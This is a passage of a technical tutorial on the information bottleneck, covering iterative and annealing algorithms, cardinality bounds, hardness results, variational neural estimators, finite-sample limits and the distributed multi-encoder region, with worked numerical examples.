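Suppose X has four equally likely values, for which the probability that Y = 1 is 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. X takes 2 bits to describe and contains 0.405 bits of information about Y. Assigning one codeword to the first two values and another to the last two halves the description to 1 bit and keeps 0.390 bits of the information about Y. The probability that Y = 1 is 0.85 given the first codeword and 0.15 given the second.

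The loop starts from this grouping at β = 5. The first value's divergence (in nats) is 0.011 to its own codeword and 1.399 to the other. The codewords are equally common, so the odds of assigning the value to its own codeword are exp(5 × 1.388), about 1,030 to 1, or a probability of 0.999. For the second value, the divergences are 0.009 and 1.050, which give a probability of 0.995. The other two values have the same probabilities by symmetry. The first codeword now includes some of the 0.2 and 0.1 observations, so its prediction drops from 0.85 to 0.848. After a few more rounds, the third decimal stops changing.

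The table shows where the loop settles at several values of β, when the two codewords start out different.

| β | First value to its codeword | Second value to its codeword | Complexity R | Relevance Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.2 | 0.836 | 0.772 | 0.291 | 0.139 |
| 3 | 0.975 | 0.940 | 0.753 | 0.325 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.969 | 0.385 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.390 |

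At β = 5, the soft encoder scores −0.956 bits on the original objective, against −0.951 for the hard grouping. The second input value is less typical of its group, so the encoder assigns it to that group's codeword with lower probability. Two codewords can preserve at most 0.390 bits of relevant information at any β, and capturing the remaining 0.014 bits requires more codewords.

### Raising β slowly

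Annealing is a common defence against bad stationary points. One starts at a small β, where everything belongs to a single codeword, and raises β in small steps, starting each run from the previous solution. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (Deja, 2026) describes a way to detect when the solution needs another codeword. The program keeps two slightly perturbed copies of every codeword, which come back together below a critical β and separate above it.

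For a binary target the critical value is easy to work out. Suppose a codeword predicts Y = 1 with probability c, and let V be the variance of p(y=1|x) among the observations assigned to it. Each pass of the loop multiplies a small difference between the two copies by

β V / [c(1 − c)].

With all four observations in one codeword, c = 0.5 and V = 0.125, so the factor is β/2 and the codeword splits at β = 2. For the codeword that merges the first two values, c = 0.85 and V = 0.0025, so its copies separate at β = 51. A codeword therefore splits when the target's distribution differs enough across the observations it merges to justify the extra bits at the current β. For a target with more than two values, an eigenvalue replaces the variance ratio. The Gaussian critical values in the previous section mark the same kind of event.

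In *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (2020), Wu and Fischer derive a condition for these transitions from the second derivative of the objective. They find that the transitions coincide with an encoder starting to distinguish a new class. Their algorithm predicted the transitions for image data sets, including MNIST.

A coarse sweep over β can make a continuous rise in relevance look like a jump because it misses the points in between. *Stable and Convexified Information Bottleneck Optimization via Symbolic Continuation and Entropy-Regularized Trajectories* (2025) reports a sudden jump near β = 1.6 for a fair bit observed with 10% errors, but the exact formula in the previous section shows that relevance rises steeply but continuously in this case.

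The loop also becomes very slow near a transition. In the example, the difference between the copies shrinks by 5% per pass at β = 1.9, so a thousandfold reduction takes about 135 passes. At β = 1.99 it takes nearly 1,400. Near a transition, a program that stops when the objective barely changes may therefore stop long before it has converged.

*The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation* (Agmon, 2023) gives a method that avoids repeating the loop at every β. A solution is an encoder that one pass of the loop leaves unchanged. Differentiating this condition with respect to β gives a linear system for the direction in which the solution moves, and a program can take a short step in that direction. At a transition, the program must identify the kind of transition, remove any redundant codeword, and continue. Near transitions, the loop slows down and this method loses accuracy.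 The method also mainly handles continuous transitions, which Agmon finds are the most common in practice. At other transitions, two solutions swap places as the best one, and following either of them smoothly past that point leads away from the curve. Annealing has the same weakness, so it improves the odds of finding the optimum but does not guarantee it.

### How many codewords to allow

The user sets the number of codewords, and setting it too low cuts off the upper part of the curve. Witsenhausen and Wyner showed that |X| + 1 codewords always suffice, where |X| is the number of values X can take. Only |X| are needed for the objective with a multiplier. Some later work confused the two bounds, as Benger, Asoodeh and Chen (2023) point out in *The Cardinality Bound on the Information Bottleneck Representations is Tight*. The bounds differ because a point on a straight stretch of the curve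 may require a mixture of two encoders.

They also prove that the extra codeword can be necessary. In their example, X has at least three equally likely values, and Y either equals X or takes one of the other values, each with the same probability. At low complexity the best encoder sometimes sends a blank and otherwise sends a codeword that favours one value of X. With only |X| codewords, one of them blank, some value of X would never be favoured. Its average probability would then be too low, which contradicts all values being equally likely.

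Binary observations are an exception. Tang and Chen (2026) prove in *On the Cardinality of Optimal Representations in the Binary-Source Information Bottleneck* that two codewords suffice for them at every complexity and for any finite target.

These bounds help little when X has a million values and Y has two. *An Alphabet-Size Bound for the Information Bottleneck Function* (Hirche, 2026) shows that one can approximate the curve with a number of codewords that depends only on the number of values of Y and the permitted error.

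One can often also shrink the table before starting by merging observations that have the same p(y|x), since an encoder gains nothing by distinguishing them. *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck* (Armstrong, 2026) proves more generally that replacing X by a summary S leaves the whole curve unchanged if Y depends on X only through S. An encoder that also records differences between observations with the same value of S wastes exactly I(U;X|S) bits.

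Averaging the encoder's probabilities over all observations with the same S leaves relevance unchanged, because those observations all give the same distribution over the target. Complexity falls by the amount of information the encoder kept about differences between them. In Armstrong's example, X consists of one useful bit and d random ones, so the full table has 2^(d+1) rows and the reduced table has two. Harremoës and Tishby had sketched the idea in 2007 for finite alphabets.

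The theorem covers only exact summaries, and a summary that is exact for one target may not be exact for another. A classifier's list of class probabilities is an exact summary if those probabilities are correct. Its single best guess usually isn't, because it doesn't distinguish a 51% chance of "cat" from a 99% chance.

### Hard clusters

Many users want each observation to belong to one cluster. Soft assignments help only because the objective penalises I(U;X). *Hard Clusters Maximize Mutual Information* (2016) proves that if the number of codewords is fixed and relevance is the only objective, some hard assignment is always optimal. This is because relevance is a convex function of the encoder, and the encoders form a polytope whose corners are the hard assignments. A convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner.

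Deja describes two ways to search for such groupings. The agglomerative method gives every observation its own cluster and repeatedly merges the pair that loses the least relevance. The loss equals the pair's combined probability times the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their predictions, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the worked example, merging the first two values loses 0.007 bits, while merging the second and third would lose 0.139. Two merges with small losses lead to the natural grouping, and a third would lose all the relevance. The method needs no starting guess, but it cannot undo a bad merge. The sequential method fixes the number of clusters, moves one observation at a time to the cluster where it loses the least relevance, and keeps the best result from several random starts.

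The deterministic bottleneck of Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, penalises H(U) instead of I(U;X). Its update sends x to the codeword with the largest value of

log p(u) − β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|u)).

The first term pulls observations towards large clusters, so small ones may lose all their observations. Because H(U) = I(U;X) + H(U|X), the two methods differ only in whether they penalize the encoder's randomness, H(U|X). Penalizing part of it gives a family of encoders between soft and hard. In the worked example, the best hard solution changes from one cluster to two at β = 2.56 and from two to four at about 70, both at higher β than the soft splits. On synthetic data, Strouse and Schwab found that the two methods score about equally on the original objective, but that the deterministic method scores much better on its own objective.

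The choice of clustering algorithm may matter less than the data being clustered. Deja used the bottleneck to group people when estimating bounds on the probability that a treatment caused an outcome. Running ordinary k-means on the same fitted outcome distributions for each person produced bounds whose widths were within 0.003 of the bottleneck's. When k-means was run on the raw covariates instead, an irrelevant pattern in them could mislead it completely.

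### Signs that a run has failed

The most common failure is collapse, in which several codewords make the same prediction. Suppose the worked example starts with the first and last values in one cluster and the middle two in the other. Both codewords then predict Y = 1 with probability 0.5. The first update assigns every observation to the two codewords with equal probability, and later updates change nothing, whatever the value of β. The program reports convergence even though the relevance is zero, a result that is correct when β is below its critical value. A run with eight codewords may likewise be using only three, which can be checked by counting the distinct predictions p(y|u).

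Another warning sign is that random starts at the same β end with different objective values, since every run above the lowest value has missed the minimum. Different encoders with the same objective value may be harmless. With three clusters in the worked example, splitting the first pair of values or the last pair gives mirror-image encoders with the same relevance.

The shape of the computed curve can also reveal errors. The true curve is concave, so a computed point below the line segment between two others cannot be optimal. Taking the upper concave envelope of all the points found repairs the plot, and random switching between encoders can achieve the points on that envelope, but the repaired curve may still lie below the true one. This test does not apply to the deterministic bottleneck with H(U) on the horizontal axis. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that its correct curve has steps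 when the observation determines the target.

For a target with few values there is a conclusive test. Treat every possible prediction r as a potential codeword, which turns the bottleneck into an ordinary rate–distortion problem with a very large codebook. The optimality condition for that problem is

Σ p(x) exp[−β D(p(y|x)‖r)] / Z(x) ≤ 1 for every r,

where the sum runs over x and Z(x) comes from the finished run. If the sum exceeds 1 for some r, a new codeword with that prediction would lower the objective. In the worked example at β = 5, the sum is exactly 1 at the two codewords' own predictions and smaller everywhere else, so the solution is a global optimum. For the collapsed solution at the same β, it reaches 2.1 at r = 0.85. With a binary target, a scan of r from 0 to 1 settles the matter. With fifty target values, one would have to search a 49-dimensional space.

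### Why no fast method works on every table

In October 2026 Bruno and Vaccaro proved that computing the optimum is NP-hard, both for the constrained problem and for the objective with a multiplier, at any fixed rational β above 1. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every instance exactly, or even always get within an additive error of order |X|^−(1+α), for any α > 0.

The proof translates CLIQUE, a known hard problem, into a bottleneck problem. CLIQUE is the problem of deciding whether a graph contains k vertices that are all connected to one another. Bruno and Vaccaro first enlarge the graph. For each original edge, they add k − 3 new vertices and connect them to one another and to the edge's two ends, forming a clique of k − 1 vertices. Every edge of the enlarged graph belongs to exactly one of these added cliques, and the enlarged graph contains a clique of size k only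 if the original graph did.

The observation X is a random edge of the enlarged graph, with a direction, and the target Y is one of its two ends, chosen by a coin flip. At β = 2, maximising the objective amounts to finding codewords with a low average value of H(Y|U=u) − ½H(X|U=u). A codeword that means "some edge within this clique of j vertices" has the value −½ log(1 − 1/j), which falls as j grows. It is 0.292 bits for three vertices and 0.208 for four. A theorem of Motzkin and Straus about graphs implies that no codeword of any kind can beat the one for the largest clique. (The paper credits ChatGPT with pointing out the theorem's relevance.)

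If the original graph has no clique of size k, the best encoder names the added clique that contains the edge. If the graph does have one, an encoder can do better by occasionally sending a special codeword for that clique instead when the edge lies in it. The gain is proportional to how often the encoder does this, while the damage to the other codewords grows only with the square of that frequency, so a small enough frequency always helps. The optimum is therefore slightly higher when the clique exists, and anyone who could compute it precisely enough could solve CLIQUE.

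This rules out a fast program that finds the optimum for every table, so the 1999 loop's lack of a global guarantee reflects the difficulty of the problem, not just a gap in the analysis. Particular tables may still be easier, because the hard instances encode difficult graphs, while tables from data may have much more helpful structure, as the solved cases do. In the hard instances, the number of target values also grows with the graph. When Y has only two or three values, one can lay a fine grid over all possible predictions and use Blahut–Arimoto to find the global optimum for that grid.

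For 1,000 observations, the theorem for the constrained problem concerns only errors of about 0.00001 bits or less, far below what matters in most applications. Bruno and Vaccaro leave open whether errors of order 1/|X|, or even a constant error, are also hard to achieve. They think the most important open problem may be designing efficient approximation algorithms with proven guarantees, and they also ask which properties of a joint distribution would make fast computation possible.

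## Estimating the trade-off from samples with a neural encoder

The iterative algorithm needs the table p(x,y), which is unknown for most data. Counting the pairs in a data set gives an estimate, but this fails for images or speech, where every observation occurs only once. Each image in the table of counts then has exactly one label, so the label appears to be a function of the image. The computed curve is therefore always Δ = min{R, H(Y)}, the pair of straight lines from the section on solved cases, regardless of what the images show. A useful encoder must also handle observations outside the sample, and a neural network can do this because it maps similar inputs to similar outputs.

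*Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) gave the standard way to train such an encoder. A program cannot compute I(U;X) or I(U;Y) exactly for a large network, so the method replaces each with a variational bound, a computable quantity whose error has a known sign.

### The two bounds

For relevance, let a second network, the decoder, turn u into a predicted distribution q(y|u). As shown earlier, its expected logarithmic loss is H(Y|U) plus the average divergence between the true p(y|u) and the prediction. Subtracting the loss from H(Y) gives

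H(Y) + E log q(y|u) = I(U;Y) − E D(p(y|u)‖q(y|u)) ≤ I(U;Y).

Complexity is the average of log [p(u|x)/p(u)]. The encoder supplies p(u|x), but p(u) is an average over every possible observation. The method replaces it with a simple distribution r(u), called the prior, which gives

E D(p(u|x)‖r(u)) = I(U;X) + D(p(u)‖r(u)) ≥ I(U;X).

Combining the two gives the loss to minimise:

E D(p(u|x)‖r(u)) − β E log q(y|u).

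Apart from the constant βH(Y), this is an upper bound on I(U;X) − β I(U;Y), with equality when the decoder and the prior are both exact. Alemi and colleagues put the multiplier on the complexity term, so the values here are the reciprocals of theirs.

The usual encoder is Gaussian. For each x, a network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every component of U, and the prior is a standard Gaussian. Each component then contributes ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats to the complexity bound.

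In the scalar Gaussian problem with snr = 3, an optimal encoder at one bit of complexity has μ = 0.433x and σ² = 0.25. U is then a standard Gaussian overall, which matches the prior, so the complexity bound is exactly 1 bit. Doubling both μ and σ changes neither mutual information, but the bound rises to 2.16 bits because U no longer matches the prior. The relevance bound also depends on the decoder. *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023) uses a Gaussian decoder with its variance fixed at 1. Here that decoder would give 0.41 bits of relevance instead of the true 0.60, because the correct variance is 0.4375.

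### One training step

The loss contains an average over u, and the distribution of u depends on the weights that training is meant to change. The reparameterisation trick moves the randomness elsewhere by writing u = μ(x) + σ(x)ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. The noise doesn't depend on the weights, so the program can differentiate through μ and σ as in any other network. One step then goes as follows:

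1. Draw a batch of pairs (x,y) from the training data.
2. Run the encoder on each x to get μ(x) and σ(x).
3. Draw ε and compute u.
4. Run the decoder on u and record −ln q(y|u).
5. Compute the divergence from the formula above.
6. Average the divergence plus β times the decoder's loss over the batch, and update both networks by gradient descent.

Zaidi and colleagues describe a similar trick for a representation with a finite set of values. It adds random noise to the log-probabilities and passes the result through a softmax, which gives a smooth approximation of a discrete choice. Lowering a temperature parameter brings the output closer to a single value.

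### What a trained model's numbers mean

If we average over the whole population, the encoder's true relevance is at least the lower bound and its true complexity is at most the upper bound. The plotted point therefore lies inside the relevance–complexity region, however poor the decoder or the prior. It shows that this trade-off is achievable, but not how much better another encoder could do. A plateau in the plotted curve may come from the data, or from a network that is too small or badly trained.

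The derivations in both papers drop H(Y) because it does not affect training, but it has to be added back before plotting relevance. For ten equally common classes, H(Y) is 3.32 bits.

The guarantee for relevance fails on the training data. Suppose a large network memorises random labels, drawn from ten classes, for the training images. The training loss falls almost to zero, and the formula gives 3.32 bits of relevance when the true value is zero. On new images labelled the same way, any decoder's expected loss is at least 3.32 bits, so the estimated relevance is zero or negative, apart from sampling error. Both terms should therefore be estimated on data not used for training or for choosing β.

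Alemi and colleagues saw a milder form of this on the MNIST digits. Allowing more complexity kept raising relevance on the training set, but not necessarily on the test set. When they penalized complexity only lightly, the network made σ nearly zero and overfitted.

### The first results and what changed afterwards

The original MNIST experiment used an encoder with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, a 256-dimensional representation, and a logistic regression decoder. It compared the method with other ways of preventing overfitting, some of which Pereyra and colleagues had tested in an earlier paper.

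| Method | Test error, Alemi and colleagues' runs | Test error, Pereyra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 1.38% | |
| Dropout | 1.34% | 1.40% |
| Label smoothing | 1.40% | 1.23% |
| Confidence penalty | 1.36% | 1.17% |
| Variational bottleneck, β = 1,000 | 1.13% | |

MNIST has 10,000 test images, so the improvement over the best earlier figure amounts to four images. Alemi and colleagues said the results were not state of the art and did not claim that the method was the best regulariser.

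A second experiment used features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, about a million photographs in a thousand classes. At β = 100 the model reached 80.12% accuracy with a complexity bound of about 45 bits. Without the complexity term it reached 78.87% with a bound of over 10,000 bits. The original network's accuracy was 80.4%. A label with a thousand possible values carries at most 10 bits, so at least 35 of the 45 bits were either irrelevant to the label or an overestimate by the bound.

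On MNIST, errors rose sharply once β fell below about 100, where the complexity dropped below the 3.32 bits needed to identify a digit. If the image determines the digit, the exact solution keeps all 3.32 bits for any β above 1. The network therefore began losing class information at far too large a β, which suggests that the cause was the bounds, the family of encoders or the training rather than the data.

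The conditional entropy bottleneck, which Fischer introduced later, penalises only I(U;X|Y), the part of the complexity that is irrelevant to the target. As *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes, it replaces the fixed prior with a separate learned distribution b(u|y) for each label. The average of log [p(u|x)/b(u|y)] is then an upper bound on I(U;X|Y). The exact objective is the ordinary one with β shifted by 1, so only the approximation changes. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) notes that Fischer's results compared favourably with those of the 2016 method and suggests that the freer prior may be the reason.

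In principle, spare dimensions in the representation need not increase the complexity bound, because a component with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input adds nothing to it. Too few dimensions do hurt performance. With two instead of 256, Alemi and colleagues got worse accuracy and a larger gap between results on training and test data.

### Covering many values of β

The basic method trains a new network for each β, so estimating a whole curve takes many training runs. *Flexible Variational Information Bottleneck* (2024) replaces the classification loss with a quadratic approximation whose best encoder has a closed form at each β. One training run then covers every value of β, though the encoders are guaranteed to be optimal only for the approximate loss. Another option is to train a single network that takes β as an extra input.

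In *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, Tavakoli and Bose (2026) ask which part of the encoder needs to depend on β. In the Gaussian vector problem, the informative directions are the same at every β, and only their weights change. For other data, they propose training features F(X) once without a complexity penalty, freezing them, and fitting a small compressor and decoder for each β.

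By Armstrong's theorem on summaries, this loses nothing if F(X) keeps all the information about the target. Tavakoli and Bose also bound the loss when F(X) loses some of that information, but the bound is weak. On MNIST they estimated that the features had lost 0.009 nats, and the bound then allows a loss of 0.39 nats. The 0.009 figure is a difference of two upper bounds, so it could be too high or too low.

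Good features are also not enough if the compressor is too restricted. Tavakoli and Bose show this with the binary case solved earlier, at an error rate of one in ten. The best encoder in that case flips the bit at random. An encoder that instead adds Gaussian noise to the bit leaves more uncertainty for some values than for others, so it does not reach the optimum for any β above 1.56.

The experiments used MNIST and three other image sets, with 5,000 training images from each, eight values of β from 2 to 200, and ten random seeds. The features were the ten class probabilities from a small convolutional network. Accuracy averaged 65.6% across the data sets and values of β, compared with 57.3% for networks trained separately at each β. Training all eight models needed an estimated 7.7 times fewer arithmetic operations than training the separate networks, but still took about half as long,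 because the many small fits take up most of the running time. A single network with β as an input reached 60.9% and took longer than either approach.

Comparing the two methods' accuracy at equal β can be misleading because they reach different complexities. The next table converts their test results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equally common classes, into bits.

| β | Frozen features: R | Frozen features: Δ | Separate networks: R | Separate networks: Δ |
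|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 22.1 | 1.36 | 30.0 | 1.56 |
| 27.8 | 8.8 | 1.24 | 9.3 | 1.44 |
| 7.5 | 4.4 | 1.10 | 3.5 | 1.08 |
| 3.9 | 2.8 | 0.95 | 1.6 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 2 the separate networks collapse to an empty representation, probably because an untrained encoder gains so little relevance per bit that the complexity penalty outweighs it before useful features can form. At β = 7.5, however, they achieve almost the same relevance as the frozen-feature method with about one bit less complexity. Across the four data sets, Tavakoli and Bose found that the two methods nearly coincide at equal complexity below about 3.6 bits, and that separate networks predict better above about 4.3 bits. Freezing the features therefore reduces the computation needed for training and prevents collapse, but it does not improve the trade-off between relevance and complexity.

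None of these points is necessarily close to the true boundary. If every photograph has one correct label, an ideal encoder gets 3.32 bits of relevance from 3.32 bits of complexity. The trained models get about a third of that relevance.

### Testing an estimator against a known curve

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Estimation of the Information Bottleneck Based on a Mapping Approach*, avoid the variational bounds. For a given decoder, the best encoder has the exponential form derived in the previous section. Substituting it into the objective removes the encoder altogether and leaves

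−E log E exp(β E[log r(y|z) | x]),

where the outer average is over x and the one inside the logarithm is over z. Here z is plain random noise, and a network r turns each value of z into a prediction of the target. Training this one network minimises the expression.

They tested it on a Gaussian pair, with X standard normal and Y equal to X plus standard normal noise. They divided the range of Y into 100 intervals and ran the method with sample sizes of 32, 64 and 128. The estimated curves moved closer to the exact one as the sample grew, as they also did for a table of nine observations and two target values. In the Gaussian test the program used the exact formula for p(y|x), so the test checks the optimisation more than the ability to learn from data.

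On MNIST, Chen and colleagues' points almost coincide with the exact curve, while the variational method of 2016 gives only a rough estimate. The comparison is less impressive because the variational method has the harder task of recognising the digits. In Chen and colleagues' method, each image enters the formula only through its label, so scrambling every pixel would leave the result unchanged. Their method also does not provide an encoder for a new image, because the exponential formula requires p(y|x) for that image.

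### How much a finite sample can establish

For finite tables, Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010), in *Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck*, bound the error of computing relevance from frequencies in a sample of size m. If the encoder was fixed in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error in I(U;Y) is at most

(3|U| + 2) log m · √log(4/δ) / √(2m) + [(|Y| + 1)(|U| + 1) − 4]/m,

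where |U| and |Y| are the numbers of codewords and target values. The number of possible observations does not appear, so a short description is much easier to evaluate than the full table is to estimate. *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2015) concludes from such bounds that samples determine the curve well for compressed representations and badly for complex ones.

This conclusion may not hold when the same sample also selects the encoder, because the simplest bound of Shamir and colleagues then grows with √(|U||X|) and so depends on the number of possible observations, |X|. Their sharper bound depends on how much p(u|x) varies with x, and is zero when the representation carries no information about x.

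The constants are also large. With ten codewords, ten classes, 10,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the formula for a fixed encoder allows an error of 4.4 nats, although relevance cannot exceed 2.3 nats. Testing the decoder on held-out data gives a much tighter guarantee. Mixing 1% of a uniform guess into the decoder's predictions keeps its loss below 6.9 nats on every image. Tavakoli and Bose use the same technique for a related certificate. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sample averages, the expected loss on new data is then at most 0.085 nats above the average over 10,000 held-out images, with 95% confidence. If the classes are known to be equally common, this gives a lower bound on relevance at the same confidence. The formula for a fixed encoder needs about 100 million samples to reach the same 0.085-nat margin.

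With a practical number of samples, no method can reliably certify a large amount of mutual information between variables about which nothing is known. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) consider any procedure that computes a lower bound on mutual information from N samples and is correct at least 99% of the time for every distribution. They prove that if N is at least 50, the computed bound is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 0.96, whatever the actual distribution. Certifying 100 bits would therefore take nearly 10¹⁴ samples.

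The proof replaces the original distribution with a simpler one. It keeps on the order of N² of the most likely outcomes and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the same number of other outcomes. In a sample of size N, those other outcomes almost never repeat under either distribution, so the pattern of repeats is nearly the same for both. The new distribution has an entropy of about 2 ln N plus a constant. A lower bound that is valid for every distribution cannot exceed this entropy for the new distribution, so it cannot exceed it for the original either. Since mutual information is at most entropy, the same limit applies to lower bounds on mutual information.

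The held-out test avoids the limit because it assumes that H(Y), a property of the distribution, is known. If the target is itself an image or a sound, nobody knows H(Y), so the limit applies to relevance too. Knowing the number of possible values also helps, but the general formula in *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) still requires more than a quarter of a million samples to give a 95% interval of ±0.1 bits for two binary variables.

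Upper bounds on entropy avoid this obstacle, because any model's average loss on new data estimates such a bound. McAllester and Stratos therefore suggest estimating mutual information as the loss from predicting one variable on its own minus the loss from predicting it from the other variable. This difference can track large values of mutual information in practice, but it is not guaranteed to be either a lower or an upper bound.

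## The region of achievable trade-offs for several encoders

The curves so far describe a single encoder that sees the whole observation, but in many systems no device sees all of it. *Distributed Information Bottleneck Method for Discrete and Gaussian Sources* (Estella Aguerri and Zaidi, 2017) gives the example of K clinics that test for the same disease. Each clinic compresses its own result and sends it to a third party, who has to make the diagnosis without seeing the original data. The clinics do not communicate with one another. The trade-off now involves K + 1 quantities: the relevance of all the reports together and the complexity of each one. An exact formula for this trade-off exists only under an assumption about the data.

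### The model and its region

The target Y is the disease, and Xₖ is the result at clinic k. Encoder k collects its results for n patients and sends one of Mₖ messages, so its complexity is Rₖ = (log Mₖ)/n bits per patient. A tuple (Δ, R₁, …, R_K) is achievable if, for some block length n, encoders with these complexities give the decoder at least nΔ bits of information about the n targets.

The assumption is that X₁, …, X_K are independent given Y. The clinics' results are correlated because they reflect the same disease. But among patients with the disease, or among those without it, an error at one clinic doesn't help predict errors at the others.

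Under this assumption, Estella Aguerri and Zaidi (2018), in *Distributed Variational Representation Learning*, state the whole region. A tuple belongs to it if some encoders p(uₖ|xₖ,t) and some distribution p(t) satisfy

Δ ≤ Σ [Rₖ − I(Xₖ;Uₖ|Y,T)] + I(Y;U of the others|T)

for every subset S of the encoders. The sum runs over the encoders in S, and "the others" are those outside it. T is a schedule that all parties share, and it can be ignored for now.

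In the inequality, the descriptions from the encoders outside S give the decoder I(Y;U of the others) bits about the target. The encoders in S send ΣRₖ more bits, but some of these describe features of the observations that are irrelevant to the target, such as a clinic's own measurement errors. The term I(Xₖ;Uₖ|Y) counts the irrelevant bits, as it did for one encoder. The encoders in S can therefore add at most the remaining bits to the relevance.

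For two encoders and a fixed schedule there are four inequalities:

- Δ ≤ I(Y;U₁,U₂)
- Δ ≤ R₁ − I(X₁;U₁|Y) + I(Y;U₂)
- Δ ≤ R₂ − I(X₂;U₂|Y) + I(Y;U₁)
- Δ ≤ R₁ + R₂ − I(X₁;U₁|Y) − I(X₂;U₂|Y)

In general there are 2^K, so ten encoders already give 1,024.

With one encoder, only Δ ≤ I(Y;U) and Δ ≤ R − I(X;U|Y) remain. Since I(X;U|Y) = I(X;U) − I(Y;U), setting Δ = I(Y;U) turns the second inequality into R ≥ I(X;U), as in the ordinary bottleneck. The second inequality also allows complexity to fall by d bits if relevance falls by d bits. This adds no new points to the region, because the slope of the bottleneck curve never exceeds 1.

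Readers who consult the sources may need to check the notation. In the 2017 paper and the coding theorem behind it, X is the target, the Ys are the observations and Q is the schedule.

### Two clinics that err one time in ten

Let Y be a fair bit and let each clinic's result be wrong with probability 0.1. Suppose both clinics send their results in full, so that Uₖ = Xₖ. Each result contains 0.531 bits about the disease and 0.469 bits of noise. The two results agree 82% of the time, so their joint entropy is 1 + h(0.18) = 1.680 bits. Subtracting the noise of both clinics leaves a relevance of 0.742 bits. The four inequalities become

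- Δ ≤ 0.742
- Δ ≤ R₁ + 0.062
- Δ ≤ R₂ + 0.062
- Δ ≤ R₁ + R₂ − 0.938

Reaching the full 0.742 bits therefore takes a sum complexity of 1.680 bits rather than 2, and either clinic can send as little as 0.680 bits if the other sends 1. These are the conditions Slepian and Wolf found for reproducing two correlated sources without error. *An Infeasibility Result for the Multiterminal Source-Coding Problem* (Wagner and Anantharam, 2005) gives them as R₁ > H(X₁|X₂), R₂ > H(X₂|X₁) and R₁ + R₂ > H(X₁,X₂). The two problems coincide here because the decoder must recover both results to keep all the information about the disease.

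The second clinic's 0.680 bits raise the relevance by 0.211 bits, from 0.531 to 0.742, and the other 0.469 bits are noise. A single encoder that saw both results would need only 1.5 bits in total. Conflicting results cancel out, so it would not have to record which clinic found what. Separate clinics cannot leave this information out because neither knows when they disagree.

Cruder reports contain less noise. In the next table, each clinic flips its result a second time at random, as the best single encoder does for binary data, though this may not be the best choice for two encoders. The last column gives the best relevance that one clinic could achieve using the whole sum complexity.

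| Second flip | Noise sent per clinic | Relevance | Sum complexity | Relevance from one clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.469 | 0.742 | 1.680 | 0.531 |
| 1% | 0.413 | 0.719 | 1.545 | 0.531 |
| 10% | 0.211 | 0.515 | 0.937 | 0.513 |
| 30% | 0.044 | 0.143 | 0.230 | 0.144 |

A second flip of 1% reduces complexity by 0.135 bits and relevance by 0.023 bits. At the bottom of the table, two equally noisy reports are slightly worse than a single, less noisy one.

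### The shared schedule

The last row shows the purpose of T. Suppose each clinic may send an average of only 0.115 bits per patient. If both use a 30% flip for every patient, the relevance is 0.143 bits. They could instead take turns, with clinic 1 sending 0.230 bits for each odd-numbered patient and clinic 2 doing the same for each even-numbered one. Each clinic would still average 0.115 bits per patient, but the relevance would rise to 0.144 bits.

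T records whose turn it is. It does not depend on the data, and all parties know it in advance, so no one needs to send it. The gain is tiny in this example, but without T the formula would leave out such points, and the region it describes might not be convex.

A single encoder does not need T, since it can switch between two encodings at random and include in U a label for the one it used. Two encoders that cannot communicate can make the same random choice only if they share it beforehand. Courtade and Weissman show that four values of T are enough for two encoders and K + 2 for K encoders, and that no Uₖ needs more values than its Xₖ. For jointly Gaussian data, Estella Aguerri and Zaidi prove that T is unnecessary.

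### Quantise, then bin

Clinic 1 can save bits by using a technique called binning, which exploits the correlation between its results and clinic 2's, even though clinic 1 never sees clinic 2's results. Suppose clinic 2 sends its results for 1,000 patients in full. Before any testing starts, the parties randomly sort all 2^1000 possible strings of results into bins. Clinic 1 then sends only the number of the bin that contains its string.

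The decoder searches that bin for a string that differs from clinic 2's in about 180 places. Roughly 2^680 strings do, and they are scattered over all the bins. If there are somewhat more than 2^680 bins, clinic 1's string is probably the only one of these in its bin. Clinic 1 has then sent a little over 680 bits instead of 1,000. The extra bits are necessary because the number of disagreements varies, but fewer are needed per patient as the block gets longer.

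For noisier descriptions, each encoder first quantises its block by picking a suitable codeword from an agreed list of about 2^(nI(Xₖ;Uₖ)), exactly as a single encoder would. It then sends the codeword's bin rather than its position in the list, and the decoder uses the correlation between the codewords to find both. This saves a total of I(U₁;U₂) bits per sample. With second flips of 10%, two encoders would send 0.531 bits each without using the correlation, or 1.062 in total, and binning reduces the total to 0.937.

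This combination, known as the Berger–Tung scheme, works whenever

R₁ ≥ I(X₁;U₁|U₂), R₂ ≥ I(X₂;U₂|U₁) and R₁ + R₂ ≥ I(X₁,X₂;U₁,U₂).

If the observations are independent given Y, the last quantity equals I(Y;U₁,U₂) + I(X₁;U₁|Y) + I(X₂;U₂|Y). The third condition then becomes the fourth inequality of the region at Δ = I(Y;U₁,U₂), and the first two conditions likewise become the second and third inequalities.

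The region also contains points where the complexities are too low for the decoder to recover both codewords. Courtade and Weissman check the corners of the region for each choice of encoders and find that a simpler scheme always does at least as well there. In that scheme, one or more encoders send nothing, and another may send its description only part of the time. For example, if R₁ = 1 and R₂ = 0, the inequalities for full results allow a relevance of only 0.062 bits. Replacing U₂ with a blank raises this to 0.531 bits.

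### Why no code can do better

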